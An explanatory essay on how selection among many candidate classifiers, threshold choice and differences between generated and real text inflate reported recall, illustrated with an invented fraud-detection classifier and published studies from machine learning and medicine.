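# Why a classifier's recall looks too high when it is tuned and tested on text from the same generator

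## Recall, tuning and testing

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Many text classifiers use just two. A spam filter separates spam from ordinary mail, a safety classifier separates requests a chatbot should refuse from requests it should answer, and a detector of machine-written text separates essays by language models from essays by people. Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier catches, so a spam filter with a recall of 0.90 lets through one spam message in ten. Misses are hard to notice once a classifier is in use because nobody reviews the messages it let pass, so people who deploy one rely heavily on the recall measured beforehand.

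To measure a classifier's recall, a developer needs examples whose correct label is known. Developers increasingly ask a language model to write these examples, and they often use the same batch to choose a classifier and to report its recall. The reported recall tends to be too high because the developer has chosen whichever classifier happened to do best on that batch, and because the batch may not closely resemble what real users write.

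### The basic measures

Take an invented case. A company wants to flag messages in which users ask its chatbot for help with fraud. A language model writes 100 such messages (the positives), and the company adds 1,000 harmless ones (the negatives). One classifier gives these counts:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 990 |

Recall is 98/(98 + 2) = 0.98. Medical writers call this sensitivity, and engineers often call it the true positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are actually positive, 98/(98 + 10), or about 0.91. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the classifier flags, 10/1,000 = 0.01. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 0.99 here.

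Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. In the lecture slides *Classification Evaluation*, O'Connor (2024) describes a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that discuss its pies. A program that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time but have a recall of zero.

Most classifiers give each message a score and flag those that score at or above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some true cases. A recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate, since a classifier that flags every message has a recall of 1.

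AUC, a common measure that needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. (It is short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.) Computing the exact AUC requires the scores, but the table gives bounds. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of a positive and a negative. Each of the 98 flagged positives scores above each of the 990 unflagged negatives, so at least 97,020 pairs are in the right order. The 2 missed positives score below the 10 flagged negatives, so at least 20 pairs are in the wrong order. The AUC is therefore between 0.9702 and 0.9998.

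All these figures are estimates from a sample, and the sample size for recall is the number of positives. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of the 300 positives in a set of 2,000 texts. Its recall is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.838 to 0.912, calculated with a formula that works well for proportions near 0 or 1. With only 30 positives, the interval at the same recall would be 0.719 to 0.955. For the fraud classifier, which found 98 out of 100, the same formula gives roughly 0.93 to 0.99. That interval accounts only for chance variation in which messages were sampled. It is valid only if the company settled on this classifier before looking at these 100 messages, and it applies only to the kind of messages this language model writes.

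### Three data sets, one source

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as relying on a single trick, which is to split the data. Developers usually split it into three parts. They fit the classifier's internal parameters to the training set. They use the validation set, also called the development set (Fleuret, *Proper evaluation protocols*), to choose among the fitted classifiers or to set the threshold. They use the test set to report performance after every choice is fixed. The test set has to be separate because a score used to make a choice is no longer an unbiased estimate of how good that choice was.

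Researchers don't always distinguish between the terms "validation set" and "test set". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use them interchangeably for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because most papers had both developed and tested their models on its validation set. How researchers used the data matters, whatever the file is called.

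Splitting a body of text does not change its source. A source is whatever produced the text, whether a generator with its prompts and settings, a dataset's collection method, or a group of users. If one language model writes 1,000 fraud requests and the company randomly splits them into training, validation and test sets, all three sets come from one source. A same-source test uses fresh examples from the source that supplied the validation set. Independent traffic is text from a source that played no part in training, selection or threshold setting, such as later messages from real users.

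A language model can reasonably be treated as a single source, because its writing is easy to recognise even though it can write in any style on request. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) gave the same open-ended prompts to eight models from eight families and trained a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after a language model had paraphrased every answer in full and the researchers had trimmed the openings and endings and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. The traces also carried over to prompts from other collections, though much less well to tightly constrained writing tasks.

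Changing a model's sampling settings, such as raising the randomness with which it picks each next word, does not help much either, because the new messages are similar to the old ones. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier that told different models apart with high accuracy did barely better than chance at telling apart one model's outputs under different sampling strategies.

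### Splitting the error in two

Let V be the chosen classifier's recall on the validation sample, S its true recall on the source of that sample, and T its true recall on independent traffic. The company reports V and wants to know T. The difference is

V − T = (V − S) + (S − T).

The equation is useful because its two bracketed terms have different causes and need different remedies. V − S is selection optimism, the amount by which the reported recall exceeds what the classifier would achieve on unlimited new examples from the same source. S − T is the source gap, the recall lost when the text comes from a different source.

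Suppose the company had tried 20 candidate classifiers on its 100 generated positives and kept the best, the one in the table. Its reported recall is 0.98, but its true recall is 0.95 on that model's fraud messages and 0.74 on traffic. (These numbers are invented too.) The classifier therefore misses 26 of every 100 real fraud requests, when the company expects it to miss 2. Of the 24-point error, 3 points are selection optimism, which comes from taking the highest of 20 noisy scores. The other 21 points are source gap, which arises because real fraud requests score lower than generated ones and the threshold suited the generated ones.

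Suppose a colleague objects to reporting a score on the validation set, and has the same language model write 1,000 new fraud messages from the same prompts. Recall on these is about 0.95. Using new messages removes the selection optimism but leaves the whole source gap, so the figure is 21 points too high even though the test set played no part in tuning.

Neither bracket has to be positive. For a single classifier fixed in advance, V falls below S about as often as above it, and only choosing between classifiers biases V − S upwards. The source gap would be negative if real users asked for help with fraud more bluntly than the language model does.

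Recht and colleagues used nearly the same equation for image classifiers. They split a drop in score into an "adaptivity gap" (here V − S), a "distribution gap" (here S − T), and a remainder for sampling error in the new test set. The equation above has no remainder because T is true recall, but estimating T from a finite sample would add one.

Recht and colleagues then rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. If years of tuning on the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had had the most chance to adapt. They lost less than older ones, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*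 (2020) later traced part of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched its images to the originals. So even people who try to sample from the same source again can end up with a slightly different one. This is much easier to avoid with generated text, at least while the model stays available and unchanged, because the same prompts can be run again. That makes S easy to measure. T takes more work, because somebody has to find and label real cases, and I suspect this is a large part of why S gets published more often.

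Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did the same with text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They tested over 100 systems built for SQuAD, a test in which a program answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, on new questions written by the original procedure. On new Wikipedia paragraphs, the systems' scores differed from their original scores by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. Scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3.0 points, so harder questions alone don't explain the systems' larger drops.

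Those systems are old, and the score is not recall, but the results show the same pattern as the fraud example, with a small loss on fresh text from the same source and a much larger loss on some new sources. Selection optimism can be much larger for a developer with a small validation set, because a score on SQuAD's 9,533 test questions varies far less by chance than recall on 100 positives.

### Where a source gap comes from

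Recall is calculated from the positives alone. If the company mixed its 100 fraud messages with 100,000 harmless ones instead of 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.01 would produce 1,000 false alarms, and precision would fall from 0.91 to 0.09, but recall would still be 0.98. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "label shift" for this kind of change, which doesn't affect recall because a class becomes more or less common while its members look the same as before.

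Recall depends on which positives are in the sample. A classifier might catch 95% of blunt fraud requests and 55% of veiled ones. Its recall would be 0.91 on a sample with nine blunt requests for every veiled one and 0.75 on an even mixture, with no change to the classifier or the threshold. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that error rates measured on one population may not carry over to another if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary separately. Fawcett, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, answered that the warning applies mainly to one of two types of domain, and that there are real problems of the other type. The warning seems to apply to requests for help with fraud. They include phishing emails, fake invoices and much else, and there is no reason to expect a language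 model to produce these in the same proportions as users.

Medical researchers have known about this for decades and call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test that looks better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are very early in pregnancy. They also simulated a test in two populations, each with the disease in 20% of people. Sensitivity was 85% in the population where many people were close to the diagnostic cut-off and 98% in the one where few were. The simulation helps reconcile the point about label shift with the frequent finding in medical papers that sensitivity varies with how common a disease is. Where a disease is rarer, the people who have it often have milder cases as well, and the mildness lowers sensitivity.

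A different mix of easy and hard positives is thus one reason for a source gap, and some evidence suggests that language models tend to write easier examples. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had language models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new items were often valid by the original guidelines, but language models found them less challenging than the items people had written. The study covered only two reading tests, and a developer can ask for harder examples. But even if every generated example is checked and is a correct positive, the set may still be easier than real traffic.

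Model-written text can also look different from text written by people, even when the goals are the same. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took goals from real conversations with chatbots, gave them to 24 simulated users built on language models, and compared the simulated users' behavior with that of the real users. On their measure, where 0 means identical distributions, two groups of real users doing coding tasks were 0.03 apart, while the closest simulator was 0.25 from the real users. For writing tasks, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41. The simulators were fairly close to real users in what they asked for, but further off in communication style.

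Such differences are easier to see in longer text. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a language model judge flagged 97% of complete generated course reviews as synthetic, against 15% of real ones. When given single sentences, it flagged only 37% of the generated ones. A validation set of one-line prompts may therefore resemble real traffic more closely than a set of long generated documents does, though differences that a judge doesn't detect could still affect a classifier's scores.

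Finally, the label can mean different things in generated and real text. A generated message is labelled fraud because somebody prompted for fraud, while a real one is labelled fraud because a reviewer read it and applied a policy. Published safety datasets differ similarly in how they define their labels. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten incompatible schemes for labelling harm, including three-class hate scales and twelve-category hazard hierarchies. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, attributes the inconsistency to research groups adopting their own taxonomies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) had to relabel nine safety datasets under a shared set of 15 categories to combine them into one benchmark of 32,460 samples. A classifier that correctly applies one definition will still miss cases that only another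 definition includes, which lowers its recall when it is tested under that other definition.

These causes can operate together. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, from concept shift, in which the correct labels change for the same inputs. It treats joint shifts, which combine the two, as the most realistic kind and warns that a remedy for only one will not correct them. The 21 points in the fraud example could come from any mix of the causes. Separating them requires a design like that of Miller and colleagues, who used the same question-writing procedure for every new source and could therefore attribute the lost points to the text.

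## How picking the best of many classifiers inflates recall

Selection optimism would arise even if real fraud requests looked exactly like generated ones. Measured recall depends partly on chance, so a developer who keeps the classifier with the highest measured recall tends to keep one whose measured recall is higher than its true recall.

### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose all 20 of the company's candidates have a true recall of 0.95 on the language model's fraud messages. On a sample of 100 such messages, a candidate catches 95 on average, but it may catch 92 or 98, depending on which messages are in the sample. The typical size of this variation is the standard error,

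SE = √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is true recall and n is the number of positives. Here it is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 0.022.

A single candidate would score 0.98 or higher about 12% of the time. If the 20 candidates make independent errors, the best of them scores that high 92% of the time. The expected best score, from an exact binomial calculation, is 0.986, which is 3.6 percentage points above every candidate's true recall.

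In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) write each candidate's score as its true performance plus an error. Even if the error averages zero for every candidate, it can be positive on average for the one with the highest score. They call this excess "selection induced bias", which is another name for selection optimism.

For K equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected best score is

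r + κ × SE,

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. For the fraud example the formula gives 0.991, slightly more than the exact 0.986, because recall cannot exceed 1 and so has less room to vary upwards than downwards. The table allows for this. It shows the expected inflation, in percentage points, for independent candidates with a true recall of 0.95.

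| Positives | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If 20 candidate classifiers each have a true recall of 95% and are tested on 30 positives, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them catches all 30. Picking that classifier gives a measured recall of 100%, which is 5 points too high, the largest inflation possible.

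Real candidates rarely make independent errors when scored on the same positives, because some messages are hard for nearly every classifier. Suppose 15 of the 100 fraud messages are hard, and each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing each hard message and never misses the others. Average recall is still 0.95, but the expected best recall among 20 candidates drops from 0.986 to about 0.98, the figure the company reported.

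*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits each candidate's error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. If the sample happens to contain few hard messages, every candidate's score rises. This shared error makes the reported recall less certain but doesn't favour one candidate over another, so only the candidate-specific part causes inflation from selection. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, the inflation is roughly √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with uncorrelated errors. In the example with 15 hard messages, ρ is about 0.3. If ρ were 0.9, the inflation would be less than a third of its uncorrelated value.

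### What counts as a candidate

K is the number of versions the developer would have kept if they had scored highest, including those abandoned after a poor score. Developers can easily undercount these. Candidates include versions retrained with a different random seed, checkpoints saved partway through training, and, if the classifier is itself a language model, versions with a reworded prompt. For a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text, each layer it could read from is also a candidate. Trying several thresholds on the same positives adds a further choice, which the next section covers.

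A developer who tries a probe on 30 layers with 5 seeds and 4 checkpoints has 600 candidates. κ grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 3.1 for 600 independent ones. Probes on neighbouring layers or from successive checkpoints probably make many of the same errors, so the 600 candidates might inflate recall no more than a few dozen independent ones would, but the developer would have to look at the scores to know.

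### How large the effect is in experiments

The clearest demonstrations use data with nothing to learn. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated data sets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and two classes that did not differ. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, tests on each part after training on the rest, and averages the results. Any classifier's true error rate on such data is 50%. Yet cross-validation estimated an error rate below 30% for the best settings on 18.5% of the data sets with one kind of classifier and on 38% with the other.

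That is close to a worst case, with tiny samples and no real signal. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied more ordinary problems, using 13 standard benchmarks and a classifier with only two settings to tune. They estimated its error rate in two ways. First, they tuned the settings once on all the data and then ran cross-validation with those settings fixed. Second, they tuned the settings afresh within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. The first method gave a lower error rate on all 13 benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. On many benchmarks, the difference was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

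A difference of one point matters little to someone deciding whether to deploy a fraud filter, and choosing between two settings leaves little room for luck. Piironen and Vehtari tested a harder case, in which a search chose among 100 input variables one at a time, using 100, 200 or 400 data points. The chosen models scored well above their fresh-data score in cross-validation. The gap narrowed with more data but was still visible at 400 data points. The two scores agreed on average for the model with no variables and the model with all of them, neither of which involved any choosing, so the gap came from the search and not from a general fault in cross-validation.

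Hu and Tang measured this inflation for prompts, which is closer to how people now build classifiers from language models. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small selection set. They also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the 600. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The same arithmetic applies to recall. At an accuracy of 0.8, 16 items give a standard error of 10 points, so a search through dozens of prompts will easily find one that scores 15 points above its true accuracy.

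The paper reports similar results for GEPA, an existing program that rewrites prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, GEPA improved the sorting of bank customers' queries by 18.8 points as measured by its own scores, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. On school mathematics problems, its scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 items, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

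### Whether it matters in practice

Theory partly supports the objection that this inflation is only a problem with tiny samples. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) analyses K equally good models, with possibly correlated errors, scored on a shared validation set. It shows that the expected excess in the top-scoring model's total score grows with the square root of the sample size, n. Recall is an average score, so its expected excess shrinks as 1/√n. The paper describes selection bias as "primarily a small-sample phenomenon".

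Recall, though, is measured only on the positives. If reviewers label 10,000 real messages and 3 in every 1,000 are requests for help with fraud, the validation set has only 30 positives and belongs in the top row of the table. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of positives, so halving it takes four times as many positives.

Recall is also inflated less when the candidates' true recalls differ. If one candidate had a true recall of 0.95 and the other 19 had 0.80, the first would almost always win on 100 positives, so its score would be nearly unbiased. De la Pena and colleagues proved that the expected excess over the best candidate's true score is no larger for unequal candidates than for equal ones. But late in development, the candidates are often small variations on one good design, and their true recalls may differ by less than the standard error.

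The effect is negligible in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026), which describes a classifier for checking whether network traffic labelled as coming from AI agents really came from them. Nair and Kurup trained two models, kept the one with the higher AUC on 352 held-out examples, and reported that same AUC. They acknowledge that this makes the scores "mildly optimistic" but call the choice immaterial, since the AUCs were 0.952 and 0.947. They seem to be right. When two candidates are equally good, the higher score exceeds the true value by half the gap between them, on average, which suggests an inflation of about 0.003 here. A more serious limitation is that the traffic was synthetic. In a related test, where training and test traffic came from the same generator, the classifier cleanly separated one kind of impostor. Nair and Kurup warn that this result does not show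 that real impostors are as easy to detect.

A second form of the objection is that a company can still pick a good classifier using inflated scores. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) tested 12 algorithms on 115 real data sets. They found that ordinary cross-validation, despite its optimistic scores, usually led to an algorithm about as good as the one nested cross-validation would choose, provided the algorithms had few settings to tune. If all 20 fraud classifiers have a true recall of 0.95, it makes no difference which one the company picks. Only the reported recall is then wrong, but the company still expects 2 misses in 100 generated messages when it should expect 5.

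Tuning many settings can produce a worse classifier. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with two settings to a more flexible version with a separate setting for each input variable. On a heart disease benchmark with 13 variables, the flexible version did better on the score used for tuning, but its error rate on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one. The extra settings had mostly let the tuning fit chance patterns in the sample.

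So the objection holds for a developer who has thousands of positive examples or only a few clearly different candidate classifiers, but not for one who has 30 or 100 positive examples and has tried dozens of near-identical classifiers. Developers of safety classifiers can easily be in the second situation because real examples of the behaviour they want to catch are often rare.

### Correcting the score

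If a developer has kept the scores of all the candidates, it is possible to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, approximate κ with a formula due to Blom,

κ ≈ Φ⁻¹((K − α)/(K − 2α + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. They set α to 0.5, which makes the estimate err on the high side. For 20 candidates it gives 1.96 instead of 1.87. They then multiply κ by the spread of the candidates' scores, which they estimate from the scores above the median. If the winner's lead over a baseline model is smaller than the result, chance alone could explain it.

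Taking the spread from the scores themselves has an advantage over the standard-error formula. An error that all the candidates share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the spread. In simulations where no candidate was really better than the baseline, the estimate closely matched the average lead of the apparent winner. However, the method was designed for a score other than recall, and it assumes that the candidates' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari provide a check for scores too erratic for this assumption, and recommend slower methods when the scores fail it. The check needs at least 10 candidates.

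Testing on new data is a simpler fix. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts of each run on 64 items not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise from having only 64 items, and they estimate that measuring improvements of a few points would take a few hundred. With the 1,000 newly generated messages in the fraud example, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

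### Nested cross-validation

Developers who cannot get more positives, and have too few to set some aside, can use nested cross-validation. With 100 positives, it might work as follows:

1. Divide the positives into five groups of 20, and divide the negatives in the same way.
2. Set one group aside. Using only the other four, repeat the whole selection process: train every candidate, compare them by cross-validation within those four groups, and choose a winner.
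3. Test that winner on the group set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other groups, then divide the total number of positives caught by 100.

In nested cross-validation, each positive counts toward recall only in the round where it had no influence on the choice of classifier. Varma and Simon found that this gave an almost unbiased estimate of the error rate, both on random data and on data where the classes really differed. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that Stone had earlier called the same procedure "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". In the simulations on random data in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, nested cross-validation gave chance-level results at every sample size. So did a plain split into training and test sets, which is easier when there is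 enough data.

The five rounds may choose five different winners, so the result measures the selection process rather than the classifier the company will deploy. It may also be slightly too low, because each round trains on only 80 positives. The method works only if a computer can repeat the selection process in each round. If an engineer read the missed messages and reworded the prompt by hand, splitting the data afterwards doesn't help, because the final prompt already reflects all 100 positives.

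Nested cross-validation does not correct for the source gap, because the 20 positives set aside in each round come from the same language model as the other 80. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* states that, for medical data, a cross-validated error rate applies to future samples only if the relationship between the measurements and the classes stays the same. The fraud company would get a recall estimate near 0.95, but its recall on its own traffic is 0.74.

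## How the choice of threshold affects reported recall

Even with only one classifier, developers have to choose a threshold. They usually do this on the validation set, and often report the recall they get there. They tend to choose the highest threshold that still reaches a target recall, the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate under a cap, or the threshold that maximises a combined score such as F1. Which rule they use affects how far reported recall exceeds true recall on the same source, and how much recall drops on a new source.

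### Aiming for a target recall

Suppose the company wants to catch at least 95% of fraud requests and has 100 generated positives. It sorts their scores and puts the threshold at the sixth lowest. The classifier misses the five messages below the threshold and flags the other 95, so its measured recall is 0.95. A much worse classifier would also get 0.95, because the company would lower the threshold until it caught 95 of the 100, but its false positive rate would be higher.

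In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of n positive scores, measured recall is (n − k + 1)/n. True recall on the same source depends on where the threshold happens to fall among all the fraud messages the language model could write, and it follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

S ~ Beta(n − k + 1, k).

To see why, we can replace each positive's score with the share of the source's positives that score lower. For any classifier, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the k-th lowest of n shares follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. True recall is one minus this k-th lowest share. The result assumes the messages are independent and ties are rare. If many messages are near-duplicates, true recall will vary more than the formula implies.

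The average of this distribution is (n − k + 1)/(n + 1), or 95/101 = 0.941 for the company, so the expected inflation is only 0.9 percentage points. The spread is a bigger problem, with a 62% chance that true recall is below 0.95 and about a 6% chance that it is below 0.90. True recall is below 0.90 when no more than five of the 100 positives come from the lowest-scoring tenth of the source. The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, using the highest threshold that gives a measured recall of at least 0.95.

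| Positives | Threshold | Measured recall | Expected true recall | Chance that true recall is below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2nd lowest score | 0.967 | 0.935 | 18% |
| 100 | 6th lowest score | 0.950 | 0.941 | 6% |
| 500 | 26th lowest score | 0.950 | 0.948 | under 0.1% |

A company that wants to be confident that true recall is at least 0.95 needs a measured recall above 0.95. With 100 positives, it can put the threshold at the second-lowest score. Measured recall is then 0.99, and there is a 96% chance that true recall is at least 0.95. The lower threshold also produces more false alarms. With fewer than 59 positives, even a threshold at the lowest score doesn't give 95% confidence.

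All of this applies to one classifier chosen in advance. If the company compares many classifiers at the same target recall and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms, this selection lowers true recall further, because a threshold that is too high by chance also reduces false alarms.

### Capping the false positive rate

A company whose reviewers can read only a limited number of flagged messages may instead use the negatives' scores to set the threshold. If it has 1,000 negatives and caps the false positive rate at 0.01, it puts the threshold just above the eleventh-highest negative score, so that the classifier flags ten negatives.

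The company does not use the positives to choose this threshold, so recall measured on them is an unbiased estimate of true recall at that threshold, as long as the company did not use them to choose the classifier either. The false positive rate now looks too low instead. Its measured value is 0.010, but its expected true value is 11/1,001, or about 0.011.

Medical researchers use the same rule when they fix a test's specificity. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* reports simulations with a target of 0.95 (a false positive rate of 0.05). In one scenario, the cut-off taken directly from the sample was too low by an average of 0.14 with samples of 50 and 0.05 with samples of 200. A cut-off that is too low produces more false positives than planned. Assuming that scores were normally distributed did not help. With samples of 50, the cut-off was then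 0.26 too low in that scenario and 0.65 too high in another. With samples of 200, it was 0.23 too low and 1.00 too high.

### Maximising a combined score

A threshold chosen to maximise a combined score depends on chance patterns in both the positives and the negatives. Medical researchers often maximise the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and they have measured how much this inflates their results. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. Studies that chose the cut-off this way would report about 90% for both with a sample of 40, and 86% with a sample of 200. The shape of the score distribution made little difference. More robust ways of choosing the cut-off reduced the bias, but they did worse when their assumptions failed.

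Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found the same thing in real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. The best cut-off in it was a score of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample. In samples of 100 people, of whom about ten would have depression, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21 and sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11 and sensitivity was 1.8 points too high on average. With the cut-off fixed at 8 in advance, average sensitivity was within a point of the true value at every sample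 size.

Only part of the 6.4 points is selection optimism. Levis and colleagues compared each sample's sensitivity with the population's sensitivity at a cut-off of 8, even when the sample had produced a different cut-off, and a test with a lower cut-off does catch more cases. Still, the results with a preset cut-off show that the error came from choosing the cut-off, not from the small sample size itself.

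Text classification researchers more often maximise F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The threshold that maximises F1 depends on how common positives are, because precision does. Suppose the scores of negatives and positives are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, both with standard deviation 1. If the validation set has equal numbers of each, the threshold with the highest F1 gives a recall of 0.94. With ten negatives for every positive, the recall is 0.80, and with 1,000 it is 0.36. A developer who adds harmless messages to a validation set and then tunes for F1 will therefore report a lower recall, even though the classifier and the positives have not changed.

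Yeste and Rosso (2026) show in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* how much the rule for choosing a threshold can matter on real text. Their classifier gives each sentence a probability of appealing to each of 19 values, such as security or achievement. They compared its labels with those of experts on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The classifier found 39% fewer mentions of values than the experts did with the common default threshold of 0.5, and 28% more with a threshold tuned for F1 averaged over the 19 values.

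A result by Lipton and colleagues can explain the overcount. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the sentences it scores at 0.3 are positive, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. For a hard task with a best F1 of about 0.34, this threshold is about 0.17. Yeste and Rosso's tuned threshold was higher, between 0.23 and 0.29, because the classifier's probabilities in that range were too high. At either threshold, the classifier flags many sentences that are more likely negative than positive.

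Yeste and Rosso recommend another rule for counting, which is to set each value's threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of validation sentences as the annotators did. These prevalence-matched thresholds brought the total to within 1% of the experts' count, with almost the same F1 as the tuned threshold.

A classifier can flag the right number of sentences and still have poor recall. If the number of flagged sentences equals the number of positives, there are as many false alarms as misses, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. Average F1 on the test data was 0.336, which implies that the classifier found only about a third of the mentions of a typical value, and false alarms made up the rest of the count. The false alarms and misses also stopped cancelling out on narrower sources. For sentences originally written in a single language, the total was off by 16.5% on average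 and by as much as 45%.

### Keeping the threshold when the source changes

In the example with two normal distributions, suppose real fraud requests score one unit lower than generated ones, with a mean of 2 instead of 3, while the negatives stay the same. Under each rule, the company keeps the threshold it set on generated text.

| Rule | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall on the original source | Recall on new positives |
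|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 1.355 | 0.088 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Highest F1, ten negatives per positive | 2.145 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| False positive rate of at most 0.01 | 2.326 | 0.010 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

These figures use true recall, so the losses are entirely source gap. The first row matches the fraud example. The other two rules start with a lower recall and lose more, 36 and 38 points. Their thresholds are closer to the middle of the positives' scores, where most of the messages are, so the same shift in scores pushes more messages below the threshold. A modest reported recall is so no more likely to hold on new text than a high one. It may only reflect a strict threshold, which makes recall more sensitive to a shift.

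AUC barely reflects these changes in recall, falling from 0.983 to 0.921 under all three rules. The contrast would be greater at the fraud classifier's false positive rate of 0.01. For recall to be 0.95 at that rate, the generated positives would need a mean score of about 3.97. If real requests again scored one unit lower, recall would fall to 0.74, while AUC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.982. A developer who looked only at AUC might conclude that the classifier worked almost as well on the new source.

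AUC averages recall over many thresholds, most of which the company would never use. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. Each such comparison uses the negative's score as a threshold, so AUC is the average recall over thresholds drawn at random from the negatives' scores. Half of these thresholds are below 0, where recall is above 0.998 on generated fraud messages and above 0.977 on real ones. Fewer than 9% are above 1.355, the most lenient of the three thresholds in the table.

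AUC can stay the same even when recall falls. If the new negatives also scored one unit lower, every positive would rank against every negative as before, so AUC would still be 0.983, but recall at the old threshold would still be 0.74. The company could then restore its original recall and false positive rate by lowering the threshold by one unit. If only the positives had shifted, the same correction would raise the false positive rate from 0.088 to 0.36. The company therefore needs new negatives as well as new positives to find out whether it can recover the lost recall without too many false positives.

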